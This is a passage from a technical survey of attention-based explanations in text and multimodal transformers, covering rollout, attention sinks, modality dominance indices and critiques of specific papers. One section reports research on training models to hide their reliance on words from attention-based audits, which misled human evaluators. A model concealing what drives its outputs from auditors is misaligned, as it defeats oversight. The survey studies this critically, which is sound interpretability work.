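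Their data also support the objection that attention weights are not free parameters. On IMDb, imposing equal weights on a trained model lowered its score by 10 points, whereas the score fell by about 2 points when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model with equal weights from the start. The rest of the model evidently adapts during training to the weights it receives.

This objection concerns whether the alternative weights count as a rival explanation, but it does not show that the original weights decided the answer. If a prediction stays the same under almost any weights, the original weights were not necessary for it, even if the attention layer could not have produced the alternatives. The objection also applies less to the removal tests, because they make the same artificial change whether items are ranked by attention or by gradient, and only the order of removal differs.

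### Models trained to hide what they use

The adversaries of Wiegreffe and Pinter only had to differ from another model. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give almost no attention to words that they needed. If $a$ is the attention mass on these words, they add the penalty

$$-\lambda\log(1-a)$$

to the training objective. With $\lambda = 1$, a mass of 0.9 costs 2.30 and a mass of 0.01 costs only 0.01. For models with many heads, they penalise either the average over the heads or the head with the largest mass, in case an auditor inspects the heads one by one.

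One of the tasks used by Pruthi and colleagues resembles a test of which source a model relies on. Each input contains a film-review sentence and the opening sentence of an unrelated Wikipedia article, and the model has to judge whether the review is positive. All the evidence is in the review, which makes up about 45 percent of the tokens. They tested a model that applies attention directly to word embeddings, an LSTM, and BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The table gives the results for BERT with the penalty on the average head.

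| Model | Accuracy without the review (%) | Ordinary training: accuracy (%) | Ordinary training: mass on review (%) | With penalty: accuracy (%) | With penalty: mass on review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
| LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | below 0.001 |

The penalised BERT relied on the review as much as before, although its reported attention to the review had almost disappeared. The two simpler models could not reduce their attention to the review without losing much of their accuracy, perhaps because they have too few parameters. The ordinary BERT, trained without the penalty, gave the review only 59 percent of its attention, not far above the review's share of the tokens. The rest went to text that was useless for the task, so attention mass greatly understated how much the answer depended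 on the review even in this model.

On simpler tasks, Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways around the penalty. One task was to classify biographies by gender using pronouns. After training, they set the LSTM's remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero, and it still classified over 99 percent of the biographies correctly, because its hidden states had carried the information to neighbouring words. The embedding model can't move information between words. Instead, its pronoun vectors became much longer during training, which compensated for their small weights, and its accuracy fell to about 50 percent when those weights were set to zero.

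The BERT experiments blocked exchanges between the forbidden words and the other words, so information from the review could reach the prediction only through the attention of a special classification token. The experiments do not show how enough of that information got through at such small attention weights.

A small study with three graduate students illustrates the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. The students saw biographies that LSTM classifiers had labeled as a physician's or a surgeon's, with words highlighted according to attention. The classifiers used gender to improve their accuracy. Participants thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention weights, but none when they saw the manipulated weights. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drives the predictions, compared with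 3.00 for the ordinary ones. An adversary built with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also concealed the role of gender, but its highlights scored only 1.00 because they usually marked a single uninformative word.

These experiments show that low attention to a source does not prove that the model ignores it. Because the penalty was designed to produce this effect, the experiments do not show that ordinary training also produces it. An auditor who relies on attention would have to know how the developer trained the model.

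### Weights have no sign

Even when a word strongly affects the output, a large attention weight on it does not show whether the word supports the answer or counts against it. Softmax produces only positive weights, while a word's effect can be positive or negative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) call this the problem of polarity in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. In one of their examples, the model classifies a restaurant review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative. Attention gives both phrases positive weights, although the praise presumably made this classification less likely.

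Their test takes the token with the largest weight, removes it and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original answer and $x^*$ is the removed token. $\Delta C$ is positive when confidence falls, which means the token supported the answer. If confidence rises, the token worked against the answer, which counts as a violation. Because removal can create unnatural inputs, Liu and colleagues average the results over three removal methods: deleting the token, setting attention to it to zero, and replacing it with a neutral token or, for an image region, a vector of zeros.

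Their models include LXMERT and VisualBERT, another early multimodal transformer. On these transformers, the most attended token worked against the answer in 45.4 percent of cases, compared with 46.8 percent for random weights. Raw attention was almost useless for telling whether its top token supported the answer. It did carry some information about the size of effects: the rank correlation between weights and the absolute effects of tokens was 0.36, compared with zero for random weights. On the simpler models with a single attention layer, the most attended token worked against the answer in 30.9 percent of cases, compared with 42.5 percent for random weights.

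Combining each weight with the gradient of the answer with respect to that weight can give it a sign. On VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs, this reduced violations from 40 to 6 percent. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations must be able to represent direction, but their own comparison suggests that direction is only part of the reason. Using only the sign of the gradient gave 27 percent, and using only its size, which contains no direction, gave 25 percent. The size seems to help by selecting a different top token. For the transformers, the best method tested combined attention and gradients across all layers and still had a violation rate of 21.2 percent.

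Polarity matters when two sources conflict. In the strawberry example, high attention to the sentence "The strawberry is red" could raise the score of "red", but it could also lower it, for instance if a later layer compares the sentence with the picture and the contradiction makes the sentence less credible. The attention mass on the sentence might be the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires changing the source or its influence and comparing the scores of "red" and "blue".

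### From one attention layer to a transformer

Most of these experiments use recurrent classifiers with one or two attention layers. Serrano and Smith leave open whether their results hold for models with many heads or with self-attention, in which the tokens of a sequence attend to one another. The experiments also test attention to individual words, whereas explaining a preference for one source usually involves adding up the attention to a whole picture or document.

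Adding up the weights by source removes some of these difficulties. Shuffling the weights among the words of a sentence leaves the sentence's total unchanged, so a classifier's tolerance of such shuffling is not evidence against using totals by source. Movement of information between words in the same sentence is not a problem either, because the information stays within the same source. But if information moves from the picture into the words of the question, attention to it is counted in the question's total instead of the picture's. This mixing can happen at many points in a transformer's earlier layers, just as an LSTM mixes information between words before a classifier's single attention layer.

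The evidence against reading low attention as low reliance applies most directly to source preference, because it includes a transformer and the hidden source was an entire sentence. The polarity results also come partly from transformers with image input, but they concern only the single most attended token. A separate test would be needed to measure how often the total attention on a whole source points in the wrong direction.

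Because models choose between only two answers in MC², as in a two-class text classifier, a change in attention may shift the probabilities considerably without changing the choice. Recording the probabilities of both answers would reveal effects that a count of changed answers misses.

The results are probably harder to interpret in deeper models. In preliminary tests by Tutek and Šnajder, shuffling the attention weights on IMDb lowered the score by 13.4 points with a one-layer LSTM but only 1.4 with three LSTM layers below the attention. They advise caution because they did not tune the deeper models separately. Liu and colleagues likewise found more polarity violations as they added layers to simple models. A transformer has attention in every layer, so if an experimenter changes the weights in only one, other layers can still bring in the same information. An unchanged answer is then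 even weaker evidence that attention did not matter than it is in a classifier with a single attention layer.

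## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

A text classifier often makes the same prediction when its attention weights change, because many of its hidden states lead to the same answer. Transformers have other features that can make a token's weight differ from its influence on the answer, and most of them follow directly from the equations.

### Weight times value

A token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight times its transformed value. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write this as $\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight position $i$ gives to token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is what the head would output if it put all its weight on that token.

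Suppose a sentence supports answer A and an image supports answer B. For simplicity, assume that each source is one token and that its transformed value is a single number, how much it favours one answer over the other. The sentence gets an attention weight of 0.8 and favours A by 0.5. The image gets a weight of 0.2 and favours B by 3. The contributions are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for B, so B wins even though the sentence received four times as much attention. Here, A would win only if the sentence got more than 6/7 (about 86 percent) of the attention.

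In a real head the transformed value is a vector. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the vectors with which the model scores the two answers in its last step, token $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\cdot(u_A-u_B)$$

to A's lead, up to a final rescaling. This covers only the direct path to the answer. Later layers also read what the head has written and may change its effect.

A head's output can also change while its attention weights stay the same, because the values depend on the outputs of earlier layers. This may happen in PaliGemma's heads, whose image share hardly changed with the question.

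A token's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. If an experimenter blocks attention to token $i$, softmax raises the other weights in proportion, and the head's output changes from $y$ to $y'$:

$$y-y'=\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y\bigr)$$

Counting A as positive, the output in the example is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Blocking the sentence gives the image all the weight and moves the output to −3, a change of 2.8. Blocking the image moves it to 0.5, a change of 0.7. The sentence contributes less than the image, but removing it has four times the effect, because its large weight left little for the image, whose value is much larger in magnitude.

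### The length of a contribution

Kobayashi and colleagues propose measuring a token's contribution by the length of its vector $f(x)$ after it is multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha$, written $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$. They compared this measure with the weights alone in BERT, using 992 text sequences from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically deviated from its average by 22 percent. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

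The correction matters most for the marker tokens that BERT adds to a text. Earlier studies had found very large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same large weights but only small contributions. For this token, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so short vectors mostly cancelled the large weights. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

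BERT also seems to discount common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, but the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so an analysis of weights alone would have missed this.

A machine translation test compared vector lengths and attention weights against reference alignments, an external record of which words correspond in German sentences and their English translations. Vector lengths recovered these alignments more accurately than attention weights did.

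But a length has no direction, so it doesn't show how a value affects the choice between A and B. Suppose the sentence's value in the example above also has a component of size 4 that is unrelated to this choice, perhaps because it carries grammar. The value's length is then $\sqrt{0.5^2+4^2}=4.03$, which becomes 3.22 after weighting, compared with 0.6 for the image. The norm-based measure ranks the sentence far above the image, even though the image still determines which answer this head favors. Adding up lengths over a whole source can also mislead, because two tokens that push the answer equally hard in opposite directions get a large total but have no net effect. The measure estimates how much a head takes from a token better than weights do, but it has the same polarity problem that Liu and colleagues found in weights.

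### Information that has moved between positions

Even an exact measure of contribution covers only what a head takes from a position, and after the first layer that position also holds information from other tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that input information mixed strongly, although tokens kept much of their identity. That identity faded gradually with depth, so labelling positions as "text" or "image" becomes less accurate in later layers.

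In models like LLaVA, the image comes before the user's question, so the question tokens can carry information from the image, but the image tokens cannot carry information from the question. Counting attention by position therefore tends to overstate the question's influence, but not the image's.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods for tracing attention back to the input. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path through the layers and adds up the paths. Since every token also keeps its own running vector, the method adds extra weights for this residual connection. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies to image classifiers, each layer $\ell$ has the matrix

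$$\hat A^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\,\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12\,I$$

where $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ is the average of the attention matrices of all heads and $I$ is the identity matrix, which connects each token to itself. The rollout is the product of these matrices over all layers, $R=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$.

A model might have two layers and three positions: an image token, the word "strawberry" and the answering position. In the first layer, "strawberry" gives a weight of 0.6 to the image and 0.4 to itself, while the answering position attends only to itself. In the second, the answering position gives 0.8 to "strawberry", 0.2 to itself and nothing to the image. Rollout halves the weight from "strawberry" to the image to 0.3, and the weight from the answering position to "strawberry" to 0.4. The rollout from the answering position to the image is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, although the answering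 position does not attend directly to the image in either layer.

Attention flow uses the same network of weights but treats each weight as the capacity of a connection. It then computes the largest possible flow between the answering position and an input token. The path to the image has capacities of 0.4 and 0.3, so at most 0.3 can pass.

| Input token | Weight in the second layer | Rollout | Flow |
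|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| "Strawberry" | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Answering position | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The flows add up to 1.3 because each calculation can use the full capacity of the same connection, so they are not shares of the answer. Flow also becomes harder to compute as the input grows. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and about 16 for flow, and *AtMan* (2023) rejects flow as too demanding for large language models.

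Both methods use weights and ignore the transformed values. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), rollout assumes that the identities of input tokens combine linearly based on the attention weights. It also treats all heads as equally important and, in the version above, assigns half of every update to the residual connection. Without the residual connection, the image's rollout in the example would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, four times as high. The residual connection's true share depends on the lengths of the vectors, which vary between tokens and layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix represents, not for the model's hidden states.

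Rollout is also limited for questions of preference because it doesn't depend on the answer being explained. In the strawberry example, the same prompt yields the same values whether that answer is "red" or "blue". Rollout can at best estimate how much of a source has reached the answering position.

*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* reports that both methods still correlate better than raw attention with gradient-based importance scores. *AtMan* reports less favourable results for rollout, which it adapted to a generative model with image input and tested on locating the relevant parts of the input. On photographs, rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for AtMan's method. On text passages, the scores were 23.1 for rollout and 73.7 for AtMan. Much of the attention piled up on the last two image patches, possibly because each position can draw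 only on earlier ones. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who also note that rollout was meant for encoder models that classify their input.

### Different weights, same output

Even within one head, different weights can produce the same output. Suppose a text token has the value 2 and two image tokens have the values 1 and 3. Putting all the weight on the text token gives 2, and so does putting half on each image token. The total weight on the image tokens is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same number.

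Real values are vectors, which makes such coincidences harder when there are few tokens. With many tokens they are unavoidable. If the rows of a matrix $T$ are the transformed values of all tokens, then for any set of changes $z$ with $z^{\top}T=0$,

$$(\alpha+z)^{\top}T=\alpha^{\top}T$$

Brunner and colleagues show that attention weights are not identifiable when the sequence is longer than the head's dimension, meaning that different weights can produce the same output. In LLaVA-1.5, each head's value vectors have 128 dimensions, and an image has 576 tokens. Keeping the output fixed imposes 128 conditions on the image's weights, and keeping their sum fixed imposes one more. That leaves at least 447 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output, provided the changes are small enough to keep all weights positive.

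Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect and call what remains effective attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that effective attention is no longer a probability distribution, so one can't describe a source's total as its share of the attention. The paper proposes a different projection, called efficient attention, that does produce a probability distribution.

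*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues leave out how a head produces its weights. The head computes them from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce the alternative weights. In LLaVA-1.5 the query also has 128 numbers, as many as the value, so a change in the query alone will generally change the output. This objection resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that weights are not free parameters, and it similarly limits what Brunner and colleagues' result shows about ordinary runs. The result still matters for experiments that edit the weights directly. An experimenter could move attention from the image to the text, see no change in the answer and conclude that neither source mattered, when the answer stayed the same only because the edit left the head's output unchanged.

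### Attention sinks

A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it, and trained models often put much of this weight on a few tokens with little content, called attention sinks. BERT's separator token is an example, and in models that generate text, the sink is often the first token.

Images contain sinks as well. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives high weights to certain image tokens whatever word it is processing, such as "knife" or "cup". The running vectors of these tokens have extreme values in the same two entries as the first token's, so Kang and colleagues use those entries to define sinks. They divide a vector's entries by their root mean square and classify the token as a sink if either of the two is at least 20 in absolute value. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, an entry at this threshold accounts for almost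 a tenth of the squared length.

Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens' attention to the visual sinks, which hardly affected performance. Blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered performance considerably. The sinks' weighted vectors were also much shorter than those of other image tokens. A model can therefore give the image high attention weights but make little use of it, so Kang and colleagues recommend judging a head by the share of its image attention that falls outside the sinks. Blocking the image in heads with a high share reduced accuracy more than blocking it in randomly chosen heads.

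A sink's weight matters even when its contribution is small. If a sink has a value near zero, blocking it multiplies the head's output by $1/(1-\alpha)$, according to the removal formula above. The output grows by 11 percent for a sink with a weight of 0.1, but becomes ten times as large for one with a weight of 0.9. When Kang and colleagues moved 60 percent of the sinks' weight to other image tokens in selected heads, performance improved slightly. When they did this in all heads, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks. In a head that gives 0.9 to sinks and 0.05 to ordinary image tokens, this change raises the weight on those image tokens to 0.59, almost twelve times the original.

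This fits the most common account of what sinks do. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a head in BERT attends to the separator when it has nothing to add, and Kobayashi and colleagues take the short vectors as support for this. Short vectors explain how a head can add little despite large weights, but they do not show that the head would otherwise have found nothing relevant.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the extreme values associated with sinks appear in the second layer and persist to the last. Earlier research on language models traced the first token's extreme values to MLPs in early layers, which write large values into the running vector. Kang and colleagues suspect the same cause for visual sinks. The same entries are affected in the underlying language model, which suggests that multimodal models inherit the mechanism from their text training. Studies of language and vision models found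 that sinks emerge only after enough training on large amounts of data.

Why particular patches become sinks is still an open question. Kang and colleagues found that sinks lie in the background only modestly more often than image tokens overall. In one set of photographs, 90.5 percent of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9 percent of all image tokens. In another, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 percent. Most background patches are not sinks, so lying in the background can't be what singles these patches out.

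Attention sinks can bias a comparison of modalities in either direction. Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to the first token, which is a text token and a sink, 0.10 to the question, and 0.20 to the image, including 0.05 to visual sinks. Text receives 80% of the total and the image 20%. Removing the sinks leaves 0.10 for the question and 0.15 for the image, so the image receives 60% of the remainder. With a larger visual sink, the correction could favour text instead. Attention per token also depends on how many tokens each source has, and removing the sinks does not correct for this.

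Rollout makes the problem worse in models where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so any attribution that reaches it stays there. If every other position puts half of its attention on the first token, rollout moves a quarter of the remaining attribution there at each layer, once it averages in the residual connection. After 32 layers, only $0.75^{32}$, or about 0.01 percent, is left for all the other tokens. Rollout therefore attributes almost the entire answer to a token that contains no information about the image or the question.

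### Paths without attention weights

Each layer also changes the running vector in ways that the attention weights do not describe. In a simplified form of the notation of Kang and colleagues, a layer computes

$$\hat x=x+\sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x),\qquad x'=\hat x+\mathrm{MLP}(\hat x)$$

Only the sum over heads contains attention weights.

In the worked example, the head favoured B by 0.2. If the running vector already favoured A by 1 before this layer, A still leads by 0.8 afterwards. A's earlier lead might come from other heads or from stored knowledge. Reading this head's weights, or even calculating its exact contributions, would not reveal that lead. Adding up the contributions of all heads in all layers would still leave out what the MLPs add.

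An MLP also makes it harder to divide an effect between sources. Suppose a unit adds a text signal and an image signal, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If both signals are 0.6, the output is 0.2, but with either signal alone it is zero. Removing either source therefore lowers the output by 0.2, and the two effects add up to 0.4, twice the actual output. A Shapley calculation would assign 0.1 to each source, but this is a convention for dividing a joint effect, because the unit has no separate contributions to recover.

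### The bias theorem in CausalPrune

These arguments show that weights and effects can differ, but not by how much. In *CausalPrune*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim to have an exact expression for the difference. They aim to speed up multimodal models by discarding image tokens that matter little to the output. Many existing methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention, but Zheng and colleagues argue that some of these can be irrelevant. For example, a model asked for the colour of a car on a beach might attend to the sand because cars and beaches often appeared together in its training data.

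They define the causal importance of an image token $v_i$ as the size of the change in the output scores $Y$ when one replaces the token with a neutral mask:

$$C(v_i)=\bigl\lVert \bar Y_{\text{kept}}-\bar Y_{\text{masked}}\bigr\rVert_2$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{kept}}$ and $\bar Y_{\text{masked}}$ are the average output scores when an experimenter sets the token to its actual vector or to the mask. If $A_i$ is the average attention that the token receives from the text tokens in a given layer, the theorem states

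$$\mathbb{E}[A_i]=C(v_i)+\sum_{k\neq i}\beta_{ik}\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_i,v_k)$$

The sum is the bias, which depends on how strongly the token's vector covaries with those of other image tokens, and $\beta_{ik}$ is the sensitivity of attention to this covariance. Patches of the same image are usually correlated, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that attention is generally a biased estimate of causal importance.

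The equation cannot hold in general, because its two sides are on different scales. If a model's last step is changed to double all output scores, $C(v_i)$ doubles, but the most likely answer, the attention weights, the covariances and the sensitivities stay the same. The equation can hold for both the original and the changed model only if the token has no effect. Also, an attention weight can't exceed 1, whereas a change in thousands of output scores can have any size.

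The proof does not establish the link either. It expands the softmax in terms of queries and keys but never uses the values. This omission matters because a token whose value vector is zero contributes nothing through that head, whatever its attention weight. The proof also divides each token's vector into a causally relevant part and a spurious part without showing how to find them. The causal importance $C(v_i)$ then appears in the final equation without a derivation.

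Another weakness is that the expansion assumes nearly uniform attention. For a token whose score is 5 above the average, the exponential is 148, but the polynomial that replaces it in the proof gives 18.5. The approximation therefore fails for attention sinks, which score far above the average. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the higher-order term matters when scores vary widely, but treat it as an additional bias.

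The theorem also attributes the whole difference between attention and effect to confounding, meaning that a common cause, here the image, makes tokens vary together. Confounding can mislead someone who compares many images. But with a single image, an experimenter can mask one token, keep the others fixed and rerun the model, and correlations between patches don't affect the result. Attention and effect can still differ in this test because of the value vectors and the paths outside attention.

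Zheng and colleagues adjust for the text tokens to correct their own score for confounding. By their definition, a valid adjustment must block every path that connects an image token to the output through a common cause. Their causal diagram has such a path, which runs from one image token back to the image and then through another image token to the output. Adjusting for the text tokens can't block this path because they don't lie on it. Their guarantees for the corrected score rely on the adjustment being valid, but their bias theorem doesn't.

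The pruning experiments are separate evidence that attention ranks image tokens poorly. With 128 of 576 image tokens left in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attention-based method FastV averaged 58.5 points over ten benchmarks, compared with 63.2 for CausalPrune and 63.4 for the unpruned model. A version of CausalPrune that used only a gradient score reached 62.0, and removing only the correction for confounding from the full method lowered its average to 62.5. Most of the advantage over FastV therefore does not depend on that correction. Some of it may come from when tokens are removed rather than how they are ranked, since FastV selects tokens in an early layer and CausalPrune removes them in stages at layers 8, 16 and 24.

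Zheng and colleagues also report that the advantage over FastV grew from about 0.2 percent to more than 3 percent as the spurious correlation between image and text increased. They define the strength of this correlation as an average cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, yet they report values above 4, so it is unclear what they measured. None of these results compares an image with a sentence. CausalPrune ranks image tokens against one another, and a method can rank them badly and still give an accurate total for the whole image.

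## How much attention each modality receives

Many researchers record a multimodal model's attention weights without intervening in the model, then add them up by modality. These totals are the main evidence for text dominance, the finding that a text token receives more attention on average than a token of another modality. They don't correct for the size of the value vectors, for attention sinks or for the mixing of information between positions, so on their own they could at most predict which source a model will follow. The results also depend heavily on what the researchers count.

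### Choices in counting

A researcher first has to choose which tokens' attention weights to count. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) adds up the weights that the last token gives to each modality in each layer. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) combines the weights that all text tokens give to the image, and *When Language Overrules* averages over the tokens of the generated answer. These methods can give different results for the same run if information from the image reaches the last token through words in the question.

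Most counts also average over heads. If one head gives the image 0.9 of its attention and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as for two heads that each split their attention equally. This average is misleading if only one of the two heads affects the answer.

The next choice is which tokens to include in the total. While a model writes its answer, it also attends to the words it has already written. *When Language Overrules* leaves those weights out and rescales the rest so that the weights on the input sum to 1. Without this step, the image's mass can fall just because the answer gets longer. The first token is often an attention sink, and most counts would treat it as text. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, set the attention to this token to zero. The definitions in *When Language Overrules* make no exception for it.

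### The Modality Dominance Index and the Attention Efficiency Index

*When Language Overrules* uses two indices. Let $A_T$ be the attention mass on the text tokens of the input, $A_O$ the mass on all other input tokens, and $|T|$ and $|O|$ the numbers of these tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares attention per token:

$$\mathrm{MDI}=\frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}$$

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens:

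$$\mathrm{AEI}=\frac{A_T/(A_T+A_O)}{|T|/(|T|+|O|)}$$

Both equal 1 if every token receives the same attention, and both exceed 1 if text tokens receive more than average.

In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on exam-style questions with images from the benchmark MMMU-Pro, the image received more total attention than the text (a mass of 0.544 versus 0.456). But the image had 3,584 tokens and the text had an average of 118.6, so an average text token received about 25 times as much attention as an average image token (0.00385 versus 0.00015).

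The published MDI is 33.10, because the paper computes attention per token for each question before averaging over questions. Suppose two questions have 50 and 200 text tokens, and text receives an attention mass of 0.4 in each. Attention per text token is 0.008 for the first and 0.002 for the second, which averages to 0.005. Dividing 0.4 by the average length of 125 tokens would instead give 0.0032. Questions with little text therefore have a disproportionate effect on the index.

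For the AEI, the text's share of the tokens is 118.6 / 3,702.6, or 3.2 percent, and 0.456 / 0.0320 = 14.24, exactly the published value. The paper presents the two indices as complementary, but if $q$ is the text's share of the tokens and both indices use the same averages, then

$$\mathrm{AEI}=\frac{\mathrm{MDI}}{1+q\,(\mathrm{MDI}-1)}$$

The MDI and the token counts therefore determine the AEI. The AEI reaches its maximum of $1/q$, or 31.2 in this example, when the text receives all the attention, whereas the MDI has no upper limit.

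The first token can change these figures considerably. If it received half of the attention on text in the example, excluding it would lower the ratio from 25 to 13 and raise the image's share of attention from 54 to 70 percent.

Total attention and attention per token are both valid measures, but they have different uses. An attention head sums contributions from all tokens, so if value vectors are similar in size, the total is the better guide to how much a source contributes to the head's output. Attention per token is more useful for deciding whether a model could work with fewer image tokens.

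### From images to graphs

*When Language Overrules* applies the indices to five kinds of non-text input. These are its figures for the last two layers, with the original inputs:

| Input | Model | Text tokens | Other tokens | Text's share of attention (%) | MDI | AEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 118.6 | 3,584.0 | 45.6 | 33.10 | 14.24 |
| Image | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 117.3 | 576.0 | 71.6 | 15.63 | 3.36 |
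| Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.8 | 3,584.0 | 44.8 | 86.95 | 47.84 |
| Video | VideoLLaMA3-7B | 15.2 | 2,338.9 | 49.1 | 157.53 | 76.26 |
| Audio | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 71.0 | 80.0 | 50.7 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Time series | ChatTS-14B | 67.1 | 32.5 | 92.4 | 3.52 | 1.37 |
| Graph | GraphGPT-7B | 596.9 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The published figures are not fully consistent. LLaVA-1.5's attention share and token counts give an AEI of 4.23, not 3.36.

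On this evidence, the paper describes text dominance as pervasive, with graphs as the exception. The text's share of the attention gives a different picture. It is highest for time series and graphs, although the graph model has the lowest MDI, and it is below half in the three rows where the MDI is largest. The reason becomes clear if one rewrites the MDI as

$$\mathrm{MDI}=\frac{A_T}{A_O}\times\frac{|O|}{|T|}$$

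VideoLLaMA3 divides its attention almost equally between text and video, so the left factor is 0.96. The right factor is 154, because the video has 154 times as many tokens as the text. Its MDI, the highest in the table, therefore comes almost entirely from the difference in input length. The graph model gives text six times as much attention as it gives the graph, but its input has 24 times as many text tokens as graph tokens, so its MDI is below 1.

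An MDI of 1 indicates neutrality only if a neutral model would give every token equal attention. By that standard, VideoLLaMA3 should give its short question less than 1 percent of the attention. If a neutral model would instead divide its attention equally between the question and the video, its MDI for these videos should be about 154, and the observed value would indicate almost no dominance.

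The index also varies widely between benchmarks for a single model. On MVBench, another video benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a late-layer MDI of 523.83, six times its value in the table. Because audio, time series and graphs each have only one model and one benchmark, the differences between them may come from the models or the tasks.

### Changes from layer to layer

In many models, the image receives most of its attention in the early layers. Its share of attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 95.1 percent in the first two layers to 65.2 percent in the middle two and 54.4 percent in the last two. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it fell from 82.5 to 40.5 and then 28.4 percent. *Buried in Textual Debt* calls this decline well documented and adds that deep layers attend almost entirely to text. That overstates the decline in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the image still received more than half of the attention in the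 last two layers.

Some models show the opposite pattern. In Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL, the image's share of attention rose from 28.5 to 45.3 and then 52.6 percent. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) also describes a model whose attention to visual tokens is minimal in early layers and increases in deeper ones.

Kimi-VL's results cast doubt on the conclusion in *When Language Overrules* that text dominance typically intensifies with depth. The paper's main table shows Kimi-VL's MDI rising from 2.27 to 28.39, but the attention per token in its appendix implies a fall from about 8.5 to 2.8. The published AEI also falls, from 3.91 to 2.59. The 28.39 may have a misplaced decimal point. In the two larger Qwen2.5-VL models, the MDI rose and then fell. In the 72B model, it was 9.33 in the early pair of layers, 92.21 in the middle pair and 24.46 in the last pair, so the measured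 text dominance depends heavily on the layers chosen. For audio, the MDI fell from 3.24 in the middle layers to 1.16 in the last, but these values are hard to compare because one calculation used an average of 122 tokens per recording and the other used 80.

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) tested models on a task they had to learn from four worked examples, given either as pictures or as sentences. Each example contained several shapes and named the odd one out, and the model had to infer whether to look for an unusual colour or an unusual shape. For every layer, Wang and Li compared the average attention from the last token to each text token and each image token in the examples. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text tokens received more attention in all layers, and image tokens received very little. Gemma-3-12B alternated between layers in which text tokens received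 more and layers in which image tokens did.

Wang and Li take both patterns as signs that the models process modalities one after the other instead of combining them. However, a token's running vector keeps what earlier layers added, so a model can combine a picture and a sentence even if it attends to them in different layers. Also, a layer that gives more attention per token to text than to images can still give the images more in total, as the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B do on MMMU-Pro. The models differed less in their answers than in their attention. When pictures replaced sentences, accuracy dropped from 88.4 to 63.6 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 91.4 to 72.9 percent in Gemma-3-12B.

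Their other measurements suggest that looking only at the last token gives an incomplete view. In the middle layers, the answer labels in the examples attended strongly to the correct object in each picture, while the last token barely attended to the labels or the objects. Information from the pictures could therefore reach the last token later through the labels, and a count by modality would record it as text. In one case that Wang and Li examined head by head, only a few heads attended noticeably to the worked examples, so an average over all heads mostly reflected inactive ones.

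Total attention also doesn't show where in the image the attention goes. When Wang and Li spread the attention evenly over image tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 69 to 45 percent, about the same as without worked examples. The MDI would not have changed if the image's total attention stayed the same.

### Reports and scans in a clinical test

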